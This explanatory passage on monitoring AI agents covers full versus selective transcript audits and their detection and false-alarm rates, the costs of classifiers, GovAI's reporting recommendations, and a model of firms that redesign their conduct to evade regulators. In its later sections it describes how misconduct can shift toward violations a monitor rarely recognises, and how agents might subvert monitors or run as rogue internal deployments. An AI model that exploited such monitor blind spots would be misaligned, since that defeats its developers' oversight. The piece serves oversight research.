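The full audit caught 66 unsafe runs and the refined selective audit caught 59, but the full audit also raised eight false alarms, compared with four for the selective audit. Before refinement, the selective audit examined nearly three times as many actions but caught about half as many unsafe runs, so good instructions and well-chosen actions can evidently matter more than the number of actions examined.

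Only part of the full audit's advantage came from reading actions that the rules had skipped. It caught ten unsafe runs that the refined selective audit missed, but in five of those the selective auditor had read the relevant actions and judged them too mildly. When the researchers dropped the rule that three suspicious ratings flag a run, the full audit's detection rate fell to 61.7%, slightly below the selective audit's 63.0%. Reading more actions gives an auditor more chances to reach three suspicious ratings. That helps catch misconduct spread over many small steps, but it can also flag a long, innocent task.

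Both detection rates include 14 unsafe runs that the researchers counted as detected because the auditing model's provider refused to process the transcripts. Without those runs, the rates would be at least 64.2% for the full audit and 55.6% for the selective one. The selective audit's false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since it was 24.2% on a separate set of validation runs.

Zhang and colleagues also built two small systems of cooperating agents, one under attack from outside and the other containing a compromised agent. Selective auditing used 82% fewer tokens in the first and 86% fewer in the second. Both kinds of audit caught every attack and raised no false alarms, but each system had only ten attack runs and ten innocent ones. An auditor that catches 75% of attacks would still catch all ten about one time in 18. Most of the savings came from innocent runs, where the rules selected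 one action in the first system and none in the second. A company whose agents handle sensitive files all day would probably save less.

### What it costs to read everything

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that screens all of a model's traffic for users seeking help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The system was not built to catch misconduct by agents. The paper reports that the first version increased computing by 23.7% and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The new version adds about 1% to computing and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries.

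The new system costs little to run because a linear probe screens all exchanges and passes only about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). It costs about a fortieth as much as an earlier design that ran a larger classifier on everything. A newer classifier and better engineering account for roughly a threefold saving, and the probe and the selection account for the remaining factor of about 14. By that estimate, running the newer classifier on all traffic would add about 14% to computing costs. Many developers could afford that for their riskiest agents.

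Light screening did not obviously make the system easier to defeat. People hired to defeat it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation, though one case is too few for a precise rate. The probe's scores agreed less with the larger classifier's than two language-model classifiers' scores agreed with each other. A developer who can run two monitors may therefore learn more from two different kinds than from two similar ones.

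Agents are more expensive to monitor than conversations if the reviewer needs the whole history to judge each step. A reviewer that reads a 500-action transcript once, at the end, reads 500 actions, while one that rereads the whole history at each action reads 125,250, about 250 times as many. Providers reduce the cost by charging less for text a model has recently processed. A reviewer can also read only the latest part of the history, as Zhang and colleagues' auditor did, but then it may miss something that happened early on.

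Machine reading is becoming cheap enough that price need not decide whether to check everything. At an assumed average of $3 per million tokens, the full audit in the Purdue University study costs about 14 cents a run and the refined selective audit about 4 cents. Over a million runs, the difference is about $100,000.

False alarms would cost much more than the extra machine reading. If nearly all of those million runs were innocent and the test's rates held, the full audit would wrongly flag about 118,000 and the selective one about 59,000. Human review of the additional 59,000 at $20 each would cost about $1.2 million. If 100 of the runs were unsafe, the full audit would catch about nine more of them than the selective one. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because some of the simulated colleagues in the test pressed agents to break rules, which made even the safe runs look suspicious.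 The difference between four and eight false alarms in the test could also be due to chance. But the false-alarm rate would have to fall more than tenfold before the extra human reviews cost less than the extra machine reading.

### What reaches a person

Anthropic's classifiers avoid most of this work by automatically refusing suspicious queries, since a mistaken refusal usually does little harm. Deciding that an internal agent has sabotaged safety research is a more serious judgement, and developers leave it to people. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on overloaded review, points out that when a person is accountable for a decision, someone must also verify the AI that checked it. More accurate models don't necessarily reduce the work, because people may use them to produce more output.

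*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines how well these arrangements work when monitors read transcripts after the agent has acted. As far as GovAI knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about such monitoring of their internal agents. Both test it with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do.

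Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts. It doesn't report how many reach a human reviewer, and later filters can discard a transcript that the first monitor flagged. OpenAI compared its monitor's flags with staff reports, which was an easy test. GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of either system from what the companies publish, and makes five recommendations:

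1. Report the share of model outputs that are monitored in each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to human review.
3. Report the share of those that human reviewers escalate.
4. Report how long it takes to detect an attack.
5. Make synthetic attacks resemble the attacks that a real model might attempt.

The first three figures can be combined into a rough estimate of whether anyone would act on a real attack:

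chance of escalation = share monitored × share sent to people × share escalated

Suppose a developer monitors 95% of its agents' activity, the system flags 90% of monitored attacks for human review, and reviewers escalate 80% of those. The chance that an attack is escalated is then about 68%. Monitoring everything would raise it to 72%, but if the extra flags tired reviewers so much that they escalated only 70% of the attacks they saw, it would fall to 63%. A developer that publishes only the share of activity it monitors could therefore report 100% coverage even though attacks had become less likely to be escalated.

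The formula leaves out time, which is why the fourth recommendation matters. A reviewer who correctly escalates an attack two weeks later may have caught it too late.

Similarly, monika_j and Hobbhahn propose monitoring claims that separate coverage from detection. Their detection claim is that monitors would notice a rogue internal deployment, in which an agent operates inside the company but outside its developer's control. They deliberately leave out claims about sandboxes and blocking, so that the test is whether anyone would notice an agent subverting its monitor and disclose the incident properly.

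An evaluator can disprove the coverage claim by finding one unmonitored setting. The detection claim is harder to test because it concerns something that may never have happened, so evaluators have to rely on simulations and on cases that came close. Monitoring every setting would make the coverage claim true, but it would not show whether the detection claim is true.

Outsiders are starting to get the access they need for such tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, partly to examine whether OpenAI could detect reasoning about subversion. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded evaluators always cover the monitoring of internal agents and publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

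### When more monitoring produces more cases

Better detection can also leave the amount of harm unchanged. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator and a firm that can respond to a penalty by redesigning its conduct. The redesigned conduct is still harmful, but the regulator has to detect it again. Penalties are limited, and the model has three stable outcomes: the firm complies from the start, does harm until the regulator recognises it and then stops, or keeps redesigning indefinitely.

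A simplified version with invented figures shows how this works. A firm earns $10,000 a week from a harmful practice, pays $20,000 each time the regulator catches it, and can produce a new version for $10,000. If detection takes T weeks on average, starting the practice pays when

10,000 × T > 20,000

and redesigning it after a penalty pays when

10,000 × T > 20,000 + 10,000

So the firm never starts redesigning if detection takes less than two weeks, stops when caught if it takes two to three, and keeps redesigning if it takes longer.

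| Average time to detection | What the firm does | Cases in a year | Weeks of harm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | Keeps redesigning | 5 | 52 |
| 5 weeks | Keeps redesigning | 10 | 52 |
| 2.5 weeks | Stops when caught | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 week | Never starts | 0 | 0 |

Cutting detection time from ten weeks to five doubles the casework and prevents no harm, but a further cut to 2.5 weeks ends almost all the harm. A regulator who stopped at five weeks would therefore be wrong to take the extra cases as success, or the unchanged harm as proof that monitoring is useless. Jin and colleagues find the same kind of threshold in their full model. Until monitoring reaches that threshold, increasing it may only add to the regulator's workload.

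The firm can also use AI. If AI cuts the cost of redesign to $2,000, redesigning pays whenever detection takes more than 2.2 weeks. A regulator who needs 2.5 weeks would then go from one case a year to about 21, and the harm would continue all year.

False alarms make the threshold harder to reach when people have to confirm each case. In the simplified version, a regulator who detects violations in 2.5 weeks but needs another week to confirm them takes 3.5 weeks, which is back above the three-week limit. More sensitive monitoring can cause this delay. Suppose reviewers can handle 200 flags a week, and a monitor sends them 20 real violations and 180 false alarms. A more sensitive monitor finds 24 real violations but sends 400 flags. Reviewers who take flags in no particular order get through half of them and confirm only 12 violations, down from 20. Jin and colleagues therefore conclude that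 when human review is scarce, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

Reviewers would do better to start with the flags most likely to be real, which again means ranking them by likelihood ratio. A model in *Queue & AI* (2026) suggests that they will gradually come to do this anyway. Each minute spent checking one output delays everything behind it, so as the queue grows, it becomes worthwhile to check only the outputs more likely to contain errors. A developer who set out to check everything could therefore end up checking only some outputs without having planned to, with the chance of error needed for a check rising on busy days.

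Changing the rules may work better than adding checks. In a simulation in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), more audit capacity alone left consumer harm at 0.196 on the model's scale. Rules that adapted to firms' gaming reduced it to 0.177 with a quarter fewer audits. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes capping how much work enters review in each period and charging those who exceed their allowance. A developer could give each team a review allowance, so that a team whose agents constantly set off alarms has a reason to restrict what those agents can do.

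How far the redesign model applies to AI agents depends on who does the redesigning. It fits people who keep trying new ways to misuse an AI model. It also fits training against a monitor, where the AI model may shift to misconduct that the monitor misses, without facing anything comparable to a firm's redesign costs. It is a much poorer fit for an agent that starts each task with no memory of being caught, because the agent cannot redesign anything between tasks and the developer can repair the fault after the first detection.

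### What full coverage settles

Having a machine read every action settles part of the dispute over targeted and random checks. Agents can't move violations to a time or place that no monitor covers, and there is no random selection for them to predict at that stage. Full coverage also removes one cause of the ratchet, because every class of action stays in the records even when reviewers stop looking at it.

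But a monitor can read a violation without recognising it. In the inspection game, an agent gains on average from breaking a rule when the chance of getting caught is below 10%. If a monitor reads everything and recognises 80% of violations, the agent loses 7 on average by committing one. But if the monitor recognises one kind of violation only 5% of the time, the agent gains 0.5 on average from that kind, despite full coverage. Misconduct can then shift towards the violations the monitor tends to miss, as it did in the training runs that Wong and colleagues studied. The monitor can keep missing them if the developer retrains it only on cases it has already flagged.

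The developer therefore still has to choose between targeted and random checks at the next stage, when deciding which actions get a closer look and which cases people see. Checking the actions with the highest scores is still targeted, and the developer still needs a random sample of the rest to learn what the monitor misses. People can't do much of that sampling. In the first worked example, ten violations were hidden among 989,911 unflagged actions, so a person would have to read about 99,000 of them to expect to find one. At five minutes each, that would take about four years of full-time work.

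A slower AI reviewer can check the random sample, as OpenAI's does with 5% of unflagged actions, and people can confirm what it finds. The developer can test the human stage separately, without waiting for rare real violations, by sending synthetic attacks through the whole system. Those tests cover only the kinds of violation somebody has thought to imitate, so they can't replace the random sample.
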